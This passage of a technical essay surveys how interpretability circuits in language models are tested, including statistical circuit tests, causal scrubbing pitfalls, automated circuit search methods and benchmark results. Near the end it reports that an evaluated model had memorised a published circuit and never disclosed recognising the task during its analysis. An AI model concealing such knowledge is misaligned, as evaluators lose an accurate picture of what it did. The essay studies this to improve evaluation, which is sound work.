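Others gave more weight to what had worked. One commenter on Shlegeris's review pointed out that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. Another asked whether a circuit could still be useful if it only identified the important parts, without explaining them. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue with Neel Nanda and others, Greenblatt opened by saying that current work leaves much of models' performance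 unexplained, but that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail. A commenter replied that most researchers don't count on explaining nearly everything.

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has lowered his aims too. In an interview recorded with Robert Wiblin in July 2025, he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. Shlegeris and Greenblatt also discuss exercises in which researchers try to uncover a hidden problem in a model. Greenblatt says that noticing that particular features are active has been enough so far. Researchers can stop revising for this purpose long before they have a complete mechanism.

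## Tests of finished circuits: what a pass or a failure leaves to be done

Anyone can test a published circuit without repeating the investigation that produced it. All the tests can be chosen in advance, so this kind of verification seems least like a search. But a circuit that fails still needs repair, and when one passes, other circuits for the same behavior may pass too.

### Three tests fixed in advance

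In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) give a statistical test for each of three properties of an ideal circuit: it does the task as well as the whole model, the rest of the model can't do the task without it, and it has no unnecessary edges. The researchers keep each test's null hypothesis unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. They set the limit at 5%, so a test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

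The equivalence test runs the circuit and the model on the same inputs and counts how often the circuit scores higher. If s(C) and s(M) are the scores of the circuit and the model on a random input, the null hypothesis is

| P( s(C) > s(M) ) − 1/2 | < ε.

Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the circuit should score higher on 40% to 60% of inputs.

The independence test removes the circuit and scores what is left of the model. The null hypothesis is that these scores are unrelated to the intact model's scores on the same inputs. If the remainder scores higher on inputs where the intact model also scores higher, it probably still has some of the information the task needs. To judge how strong the relation is, the test shuffles one list of scores many times and counts how often the shuffled list matches the other list as well as the original did.

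The minimality test removes one edge of the circuit and measures the average change in score, δ. Even removing a useless edge may change the score slightly, so the researchers need something to compare δ with. They add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is useless, and remove one of its new edges. Doing this 1,000 or 10,000 times shows how large the change from a useless edge tends to be. The null hypothesis is

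P( δ(circuit edge) > δ(random added edge) ) > 0.9.

If the data reject it, the circuit edge is unnecessary.

Testing more edges creates more chances of a false alarm. If a circuit has 100 edges, all of them necessary, tests at the 5% level could wrongly reject five on average. Shi and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of edges (the Bonferroni correction). With 100 edges, each test uses the 0.05% level, and the chance of even one false alarm stays at 5% or less. The correction depends only on the number of edges, so researchers know it before the first run.

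The tests covered six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits in transformers built from short programs, so the true circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits (reversing a sequence, computing a proportion) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
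| Docstring (naming the next variable in a description of Python code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (choosing between two names) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a date with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test, indirect-object and greater-than, come from GPT-2 Small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy models. All four still did much better than chance. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, for instance, were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

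Shi and colleagues removed random circuits of increasing size from GPT-2 Small and unexpectedly found that removing everything did less damage than removing only the published circuit. One possible explanation was that every edge in the circuit is essential. To investigate, they ranked the edges by their minimality test scores and removed them gradually, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and 20% of the indirect-object circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. Because the ranking already existed, all these runs could form a second batch, but the reason for running them came from the earlier result.

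A failed minimality test shows which edges to remove, but a failed equivalence test shows only that the circuit and the model differ, and somebody then has to work out why.

### Criteria that need a search through subsets

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit backwards from the output and judged it by stricter criteria. To show why these are needed, they describe a model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task alone. C₁ is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that includes only C₁ leaves out half of the mechanism.

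Their completeness criterion therefore requires that, for every subset K of the circuit C,

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) | is small,

where F is the average score gap between the two names and M is the whole model. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still works through C₂. The difference is large, so C₁ is incomplete.

Their minimality criterion requires that, for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads for which

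| F(C without K and v) − F(C without K) | is large.

The set K accounts for backups. If a circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing a head from C₁ changes nothing until C₂ is removed too.

One subset that fails the test is enough to refute completeness, but confirming it requires checking every subset. For minimality, one suitable K shows that a head matters, but failing to find one proves little. Wang and colleagues could use the head's own group as K for most heads, but some needed a more careful choice. Removing each head changed the score gap by at least 1% of its original value.

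The greedy search found the worst failures of completeness, but the sets it found usually mixed heads from several groups and were hard to interpret. It also found equally bad sets for the 26-head circuit and for the smaller circuit without backup heads, although tests on random subsets and whole groups clearly showed that the smaller circuit was less complete.

Shi and colleagues stress that none of their tests requires a search through possible circuits. The result of a search depends on how long and how well it is done, so a poor search can make an incomplete circuit seem complete. Their tests have a limit on false alarms and take a known amount of work, but they support narrower claims. For example, removing one edge at a time can miss a group that is unnecessary as a whole, such as the cancelling components in Hadad and colleagues' toy network.

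Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion can also miss such a group. Niels and Iván, two participants in a training programme for alignment research, show this with a three-node circuit in which node A does the task alone and the other two nodes output +1 and −1, which cancel. The full circuit meets the criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and so does A alone. The circuit of A and the −1 node is incomplete, but removing the −1 node makes it complete, which is odd for a criterion meant to detect missing parts. If a researcher treats the cancelling pair as a single node, the full circuit is no longer minimal, although the computation is the same.

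*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, finds no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete or minimal.

### Wrong explanations that pass

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they don't reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. Suppose a circuit scores higher than the model on only 30% of inputs. In a sample of ten, it would typically score higher on three. But a circuit at the permitted limit of 40% would score higher on three or fewer 38% of the time, so the test can't reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a circuit passes even if it does far better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the rest.

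Causal scrubbing can also accept wrong hypotheses, and Redwood Research describes two ways this happens. In one, the hypothesis leaves out parts of the network that suppress a useful rule of thumb because it sometimes gives wrong answers. On inputs where the rule works, these parts only hurt performance, so omitting them makes the rule look more effective than it is.

Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the correct name, another adds 1, and an inhibiting head subtracts 1, for a total of 3. A hypothesis includes only the first head. The test replaces the other two heads' activations with those from an unrelated sentence, where one raises and the other lowers the score of some other name. The correct name still gets 3, so the hypothesis passes even though it omits two of the three heads.

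The other false pass comes from sampling two related quantities separately. Suppose a network's numerical answer contains two errors that are always both +1 or both −1. The answer is then always off by 2, and the average squared error is 4. If the hypothesis allows the test to draw the two errors from different inputs, they cancel half of the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. The hypothesis could then omit a component whose removal adds 2 to the average squared error and still score 100%. Splitting up an input similarly diluted the false alarms in the parenthesis checker.

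Errors on different inputs can also cancel in the average. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a network is meant to detect whether exactly one of two bits is 1, but it always returns the first bit and is right half the time. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit scores 100%, because a randomly drawn first bit is also right half the time. Looking at the loss on each input separately would reveal the mistake.

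Redwood Research addresses this with the adversary mentioned earlier, who makes a hypothesis more specific. In the example with three heads, the adversary adds the inhibiting head. That head's activation must now come from a sentence with the same answer, so the head lowers the correct name's score again, and the total drops to 2. In the example with two errors, the adversary adds that the errors belong together, and the squared error returns to 4. These additions forbid swaps the original hypothesis allowed. Shlegeris later commented that the procedure seems equivalent to choosing, from all the sets of swaps a hypothesis allows, the set that makes the hypothesis look worst.

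With an adversary, verification becomes a search over options known at the start, and the search doesn't always have to be sequential. If the hypothesis leaves out ten components and the adversary can add any combination of them, there are 1,024 versions, which researchers can score in one batch. An adversary who adds one component at a time, always the most damaging one left, needs at most 55 tests but up to ten rounds.

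The adversary may also want to describe the network in a way that isn't on any list, for instance by dividing an activation into new features. Coming up with that description is the same kind of work as generating a hypothesis. The new description may be impossible to combine with the original, because the two can divide the network into parts that don't match.

### Several explanations of the same network

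In the examples so far, wrong explanations passed because the test was weak. But several explanations may also fit perfectly. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks on toy tasks, small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

Two common strategies for explaining a network can each produce many explanations that pass their tests. In the first, researchers find a circuit and then interpret its parts. In one network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, giving more than 45,000 combinations in all. In the second, researchers start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that match its variables. This gave 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)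 of 100%. Several algorithms fitted the network perfectly, and a single algorithm could fit it in several places. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network.

Different algorithms can easily give the same answers. For example, "exactly one of p and q is true" can be computed as "p or q, but not both" or as "p without q, or q without p". The intermediate steps differ, but the answer is always the same. More tests of the same kind don't help researchers choose between candidates, because Méloux and colleagues had already tested every one and many had perfect scores. Researchers need another criterion, and Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria.

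*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) also found alternative circuits in pretrained language models, which matters because toy networks may be unusual. The questions took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question about the main character into the two-step question often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Across three models, copying all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

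Different circuits may describe the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated text from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different edges, but those extracted from one set of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a check, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

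*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports the opposite for the indirect-object task. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, fixed in advance and all from published methods, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about the model, and two circuits picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. The circuits also behaved in almost unrelated ways, so they weren't interchangeable.

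Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the extraction method, while Mahale changed the method. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of 32,491 edges, so some may have been too small to represent the mechanism. In both studies, the comparison could run as a batch once the circuits existed.

Researchers can also choose between valid explanations without new experiments. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends preferring those that are simple, fruitful and hard to vary (their details can't easily change without making the fit worse). These are reasons to prefer an explanation, but a network needn't use the simplest algorithm that fits it.

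### Revising a hypothesis and testing it again

Researchers who revise a hypothesis after a failure often test the new version on the same data. Suppose a hypothesis predicts the network's output correctly for 80% of swaps, and a researcher accepts any hypothesis that gets at least 88 out of 100 right. It has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Now suppose the researcher tries 20 versions, none better than the original, whose mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

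1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁰ ≈ 40%.

Looking at the individual failures can make the problem worse. If the researcher adds an exception for each of the 20 swaps that the original version got wrong, the new version gets all 100 of these swaps right but may still get only 80% right on others.

If the researcher lists all 20 versions beforehand, a stricter threshold is enough. Requiring 92 correct predictions instead of 88 reduces the chance that any of them passes by luck to less than 2%, and all the tests can still run in one batch. This doesn't work for versions the researcher thinks of while reading the failures, because nobody knows how many other versions different failures would have suggested.

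The simplest remedy in that case is to set aside 100 other swaps and use them only for the final version. The final version's chance of passing by luck is then 2.5% again. This confirmation adds a step because it has to wait until the revisions are finished, but it is a batch test. If the final version fails and the researcher uses that result to revise it, the next version needs new data.

When data are scarce, a reusable holdout can let researchers check many hypotheses against the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method in which researchers explore one dataset freely but check hypotheses against a second, the holdout, only through an algorithm. The algorithm reveals so little about the holdout that later checks remain valid. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle is at most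 roughly the square of the holdout's size.

Choosing each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones also takes more data. If the questions are fixed in advance, the sample only needs to grow with the logarithm of their number. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), it has to grow with about the square root when each question can depend on earlier answers, and no efficient general method can do much better. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 then takes roughly ten times as much data, compared with twice as much for questions fixed in advance.

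Interpretability researchers can often generate new inputs cheaply, so fresh data are usually the easiest solution.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, proposes another check for automatic methods. Researchers apply the whole method to B randomised networks and count how many of the resulting explanations, k, fit at least as well as the original one. The p-value, which is small if random networks rarely do so well, is

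p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Each random network goes through the same search as the real one, so the comparison accounts for the number of candidates the search tried. The 20 searches can run in parallel, but repeating a person's months of guesses and revisions 20 times would be much harder.

### Rivals on the list and rivals nobody had thought of

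Another experiment by Yavuz shows how one batch can separate rival explanations. Twelve neurons in a small Qwen model seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The original 12 had similar effects on rephrased and new questions.

These components might have carried information about the particular city, or only a constant signal that the model needs for every question. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions distinguishes the two possibilities. The replacement hardly changed the answers, and the activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that the components carried information about the city. A researcher who has already thought of the constant-signal explanation can run this control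 alongside the original test, and causal scrubbing includes such replacements automatically.

The result prompted Yavuz to design the two-step questions, where a successful swap should produce a particular wrong answer, such as "Simba".

In the two-step results, separate subsets of neurons could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference for the correct answer was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing one model's results, and calls the finding exploratory. A proper test would fix the line first and then use new questions. It could be run as a single batch, but nobody could have planned it before seeing the pattern.

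## Experiments on automatic circuit search: one edge at a time or all at once

Once a researcher has chosen a behaviour, a set of prompts and a way to represent the network as a graph, a program can do part of the hypothesis generation by searching for the edges that matter to that behaviour. Some programs test edges one at a time and others score them all at once, so comparing their results gives an idea of how much testing edges in sequence contributes to localisation.

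### How ACDC removes edges

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC to automate the patching that researchers had been doing by hand. The user supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and go through its nodes from the output back to the input.
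2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace the edge's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt, and keep all earlier removals in place.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly.
4. Delete the edge for good if this distance grew by less than τ. Otherwise, put the edge back.

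If G is the full graph and H is what remains of it, ACDC deletes an edge when

D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ.

This test compares the circuit after each removal with the circuit just before it, so small losses can add up. With τ at 0.01, a hundred removals that each increase the distance by 0.009 would increase it by 0.9 in total.

In one run on the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

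ACDC keeps earlier removals in place as it tests later edges, so the order of the edges is part of its fixed rule. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC is sensitive to this order.

The search could find the same circuit in far fewer than 32,000 rounds, though. Since ACDC deletes nearly every edge, a program could assume that each edge will be deleted and test many deletions at once. It would remove the first edge, the first two, the first three and so on in separate parallel runs, find the first edge that ACDC would have kept, and start again from there. With 68 edges to keep, this would take at most 69 rounds, but up to 2.2 million runs.

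### Scoring every edge from one backward pass

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates what would happen if a researcher patched each edge separately. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the score L as if it changed along a straight line when an edge's activation e changes:

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e.

The derivative measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in the activation. If one number in the activation falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the derivative is 4, the estimated change in the score is −2.

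One forward run on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt provide the activations, and one backward run provides all the derivatives. The program averages each edge's estimated effect over many pairs of prompts, sorts the edges by the size of that average, and keeps the top k. No edge's estimate depends on another edge's result, so the program can compute them all together before sorting.

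EAP can't use ACDC's KL divergence as its score. The divergence has its minimum of zero when the model is intact, so all its derivatives there are zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task scores, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names.

### A backup among three edges

Suppose A, B and C each send 1 to the output on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score is

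10 × (1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)) + 2c.

The first part is worth 10 if A or B sends 1, so each is a backup for the other. C adds 2, so the intact network scores 12. For simplicity, ACDC here uses the drop in this score, with a threshold of 1.

| Edge | Drop when patched alone | Drop estimated by EAP | ACDC, in the order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Deletes it; the score stays at 12 |
| B | 0 | 0 | Keeps it; the score would fall to 2 |
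| C | 2 | 2 | Keeps it; the score would fall to 10 |

The single-edge scores rank the least important edge first. Keeping only that edge gives a score of 2. ACDC keeps B because it tests B after deleting A, and its circuit scores the full 12. But the circuit leaves out A, and if ACDC had started with B, it would have left out B instead. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that ACDC likewise found only one of the two inputs in a small transformer built with this kind of either-or step.

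More exact single-edge measurements wouldn't help, because patching A alone changes nothing. Testing all eight combinations of the edges in one batch would reveal the backup, but in GPT-2 Small, even a batch of all pairs of edges would take about 512 million runs per prompt.

A batch that takes less compute also works in this example. EAP-IG, a variant of EAP, averages the derivatives at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Suppose all three activations rise together from 0 to 1. The derivatives for A and B are 10 over the first half and 0 over the second, so both average 5. C still gets 2. The ranking is now right, and all the points can be chosen beforehand. Backups in real networks don't always follow this pattern, but finding this one doesn't require a sequential search.

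### From the first comparison to current benchmarks

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with published circuits: indirect object identification, docstring and greater-than. EAP recovered the published circuit better on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

This surprised them, because EAP is a rather poor approximation of the patching that ACDC does. On the docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact single-edge effects and overstated them about twofold. Makou and colleagues explain the result by noting that ranking the edges correctly matters more than estimating the exact sizes of their effects.

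The published circuits are an imperfect standard, since the people who found them probably included some unnecessary edges and missed others. But the comparison showed that the batch method could compete with the edge-by-edge search while using a small fraction of the compute.

ACDC was still useful on the docstring task, where running it on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers now often rank edges with estimates that take little compute and then confirm them with targeted interventions.

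Newer methods haven't replaced ACDC on every task. The method in *IBCircuit* (2026) recovers the indirect-object circuit better than ACDC but the greater-than circuit less well. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a software toolkit that includes ACDC and several versions of EAP, and recommends EAP-IG as the default.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods without relying on published circuits. A method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, or a ranking from which the benchmark can build them. The benchmark patches everything outside each circuit and calculates

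faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the gap between the scores for the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with everything patched. One of its two measures, CPR (circuit performance ratio), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The other, CMD (circuit-model distance), is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

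*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on this benchmark, using test data hidden from the competitors. The table gives CPR for some of the methods on GPT-2 Small and a small Qwen model.

| Method | Type | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | Batch | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
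| EAP | Batch | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (varying the inputs) | Batch | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of three versions of EAP | Batch | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Learned search that starts from EAP-IG scores | Fixed-rule search | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of the last two rows' four methods | Both | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The learned search adjusts a weight for every edge by gradient descent, so each step depends on the one before. It improved on its EAP-IG starting point clearly in one column, slightly in another and not at all in the third. On Qwen's indirect-object task, averaging three batch methods did better than the learned search. Exact patching did worse than EAP-IG on both Qwen tasks, which again suggests that measuring one edge at a time misses something, however precise the measurement. The published tables don't include ACDC.

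In September 2026, a longer learned search, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), led the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It starts with a score of zero for every component. At each step, it picks a circuit size at random, partly patches the components that rank too low to fit, and adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour better.

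Arora and colleagues also prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the scores match, on average, a version of integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG. Their full method beat integrated gradients in their own tests, which suggests that taking further steps in sequence improves the results.

How much they add depends on the measure. Circuits that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer, on average, more than five times as strongly as the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that overshooting at some sizes can make up for poor results at others, and that large circuits dominate the score.

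Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that overshooting accounted for most of Matryoshka's advantage over their own method on CPR. They summed 1 − CMD over the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, so a perfect score would be 12. Matryoshka's published circuits scored 1.0, and the circuits from their own method scored 9.1. Matryoshka recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits on average, so overshooting doesn't explain all of its advantage.

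In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to learn the search rule. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 Small that EAP-IG ranks highest, and decides after each run which to cut next. It can cut up to 30 edges at once, or all the remaining edges out of one component. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviours and then froze it, so the rule was fixed before the search began on seven others. Earlier research had identified 44 components involved in six of those seven, and the agent's circuits included 42 of them. The agent still doesn't match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or the computation required.

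### Holding the backups still

Wang and colleagues noticed the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit only after removing the main Name Mover heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for a way to score the main heads correctly without first knowing which heads would take over.

Suppose a main head increases the right name's lead by 3, and a backup adds 2 only when the main head fails. Patching the main head then reduces the lead by only 1. But if the researcher pins the backup, holding its activation at the value from the original prompt, it can't respond, and the lead falls by 3. For a set of heads M to patch and a set W of later components to pin, the effect is

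effect(M; W) = Y(original run) − Y(M patched, W pinned),

where Y is the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers.

In GPT-2 Small without pinning, the main Name Movers scored 0.14 and the backups scored 0.74, so the backups were wrongly ranked higher. With pinning, the main Name Movers scored 1.16 and the backups scored 0.60.

Researchers rarely know which components to pin, so the method averages over many choices. In the simplest version, a program draws sets of heads at random, draws components to pin for each set, and measures each set's effect. A head's score is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of sets of the same size that don't. The sizes must match because larger sets usually do more damage. The program can draw all the sets before the first run, so this is a batch test. It accounts for backups that nobody has identified, but it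 needs a great many runs, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it only on smaller models.

For larger models they developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head the same weight.
2. Draw several sets of k heads at random, favouring heads with high weights, and pin other components if desired.
3. Patch each set and measure the effect.
4. Adjust the weights so that sets with large effects become more likely.
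5. Repeat, and move to a smaller k when the leading heads stop changing or the steps for that size run out.
6. Rank the heads by the adjustments recorded along the way.

On GPT-2 Small, the set size falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. The sets within a step can run in parallel, but the next step can't start until the new weights are available. The search follows a fixed rule and takes 30 to 150 steps, depending on the model and settings.

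Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the method with others on three models and five tasks. They measured how much of the behaviour disappeared when they patched the circuit, how faithful the circuit was, and how much more the patching harmed the task than it harmed other tasks. All three scores give extra weight to small circuits.

| Method | Type | Loss when patched | Faithfulness | Loss specific to the task |
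|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | Fixed-rule search | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time, helpful heads first | Batch | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time, largest effects first | Batch | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, helpful heads first | Batch | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka | Fixed-rule search | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The best batch almost tied with JuntaLearner. The choice between ranking heads by how much they help and ranking them by the size of their effect in either direction mattered much more than replacing the batch with a search. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues picked the best of many settings for each task, JuntaLearner's scores rose to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but the exact-patching results had no comparable tuning.

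JuntaLearner's clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. On the slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. More machines would shorten exact patching's time, but JuntaLearner's steps have to run in order. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was slower than exact patching.

Pinning helped less in training than one might expect from the Name Mover scores. Pinning all eligible components lowered all three scores on GPT-2 Small and Llama, and on the Qwen model it improved only the task-specific score. The default settings don't pin anything. Starting with large sets worked better on all three models than testing single heads throughout. Pinning and testing sets partly serve the same purpose, because testing a set that happens to contain both a main head and its backup shows their joint effect without pinning.

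### ACDC and causal scrubbing

In the comments on Redwood Research's post, a reader asked how ACDC relates to causal scrubbing. Arthur Conmy, one of ACDC's authors, replied that he thought they mostly belong to different steps of a project. Researchers use ACDC to make a general pass over the components in the hope of developing a hypothesis, and they use causal scrubbing mainly to test one. He added that Redwood had also used causal scrubbing to generate hypotheses in some of its posts.

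Another reader had asked earlier whether causal scrubbing could help find circuits as well as verify them. Someone from Redwood replied that this had been "pretty easy to do". Researchers could resample each head and MLP, find the ones whose replacement did the most harm, and then test the components that feed into them. The reader looked forward to the first paper on an interesting circuit found entirely this way.

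That procedure is a sequence of batches, like Wang and colleagues' tracing of the indirect-object circuit. ACDC combines testing and searching even more closely. An appendix to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes each ACDC step as a causal scrubbing test of a very simple hypothesis, in which every path through the network either matters or doesn't. Paths assumed to matter keep their activations, and the rest take theirs from the same corrupted prompt. ACDC reaches its final hypothesis through thousands of these small tests, which run in sequence because it uses each result to choose the next hypothesis.

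But such simple hypotheses can only localise a behaviour. The researcher still has to interpret the parts, and may have to rerun the search with different prompts or a redrawn graph.

In the docstring circuit, for example, researchers working by hand had found that head 4 in layer 1 does a different job at each of two positions in the text. ACDC found the same head, but its graph treated it as one component across all positions, so its output couldn't show the two jobs. A finer graph could separate the positions, but someone would still have to work out what the head does at each one.

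## Experiments with language-model agents that propose and test explanations

Language-model agents can now attempt to explain what each component of a circuit does, a step that circuit-finding programs leave to researchers. An agent is a language model that calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, so it can carry out the kind of open-ended search that researchers do by hand. Researchers can also give the same model a fixed set of results and ask for an explanation in one pass. Comparing the two explanations suggests how much the agent's follow-up experiments help.

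### An agent and a one-shot system on six circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). Both of their systems used Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They tested the systems on circuits from six published analyses, including the indirect-object task in two models, greater-than, and a task in which LLaMA-7B tracks which object is in which box. The circuits have between 8 and 64 components. Both systems received the list of components and had to explain what each one does.

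The agent starts with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. The logit lens translates a component's output directly into next-token predictions. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and designs experiments to tell them apart, often with new prompts. It stops when it considers one hypothesis proven. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

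For the one-shot system, the researchers ran every tool on ten prompts and drew the replacement prompts for patching at random, so all the experiments formed a batch. Claude then explained each component from the results.

Claude also grouped the components by similar function, without running any new experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5, as the judge, matched each explanation to the closest published description. Neither system consistently reproduced the published analyses, and the agent did about as well as the one-shot system.

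These scores suggest that choosing experiments in response to earlier results added little, although Haklay and colleagues argue that such scores can be misleading.

### Why the tie is hard to interpret

Claude had memorised at least one of the answers. When the researchers asked about the indirect-object circuit, Claude listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. The memorisation was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and mostly used different words from the original paper. A model that has memorised the answer has less need for follow-up experiments, so memorisation could hide an advantage of the agent.

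Claude could also guess. It said it didn't know the circuit for the task with objects in boxes, but it proposed an algorithm that links each object to its box, finds the box named in the question, and retrieves the object. This broadly agrees with the published account. Guessing is easier because researchers have described only a small number of circuits in detail, and similar roles recur in them.

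Some of the published labels are doubtful. One paper calls head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. In the boxes circuit, 40 heads share the label "value fetcher", meaning they should attend to the correct object. Over 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the correct object 90% of the time and another only 2% of the time, so an agent that described the second head accurately could lose points.

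Explanations also earn no credit for detail that the published description lacks. For head 9.9, one of the Name Movers in GPT-2 Small, the agent tried other verbs, sentences with three people, and sentences about companies. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients and doesn't work for companies. The vaguer explanation that the head copies the recipient's name would score just as well. Follow-up experiments are useful for finding such limits, so the scoring may miss much of what they add.

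To find out whether Claude relied on the experiments at all, the researchers corrupted the results for the indirect-object task. Each tool returned

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

where α is the amount of noise. Both systems did much worse when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their scores. Lower levels of noise made little difference, perhaps because Claude filled in the gaps from memory, or because it could still see the pattern. Suppose the logit lens gives the right name a probability of 90% on every prompt. With α at 0.5, the right name keeps about 45%, and another 45% goes to a random token. If that token changes from prompt to prompt, the right name still stands out over ten prompts.

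### Comparing heads by swapping them

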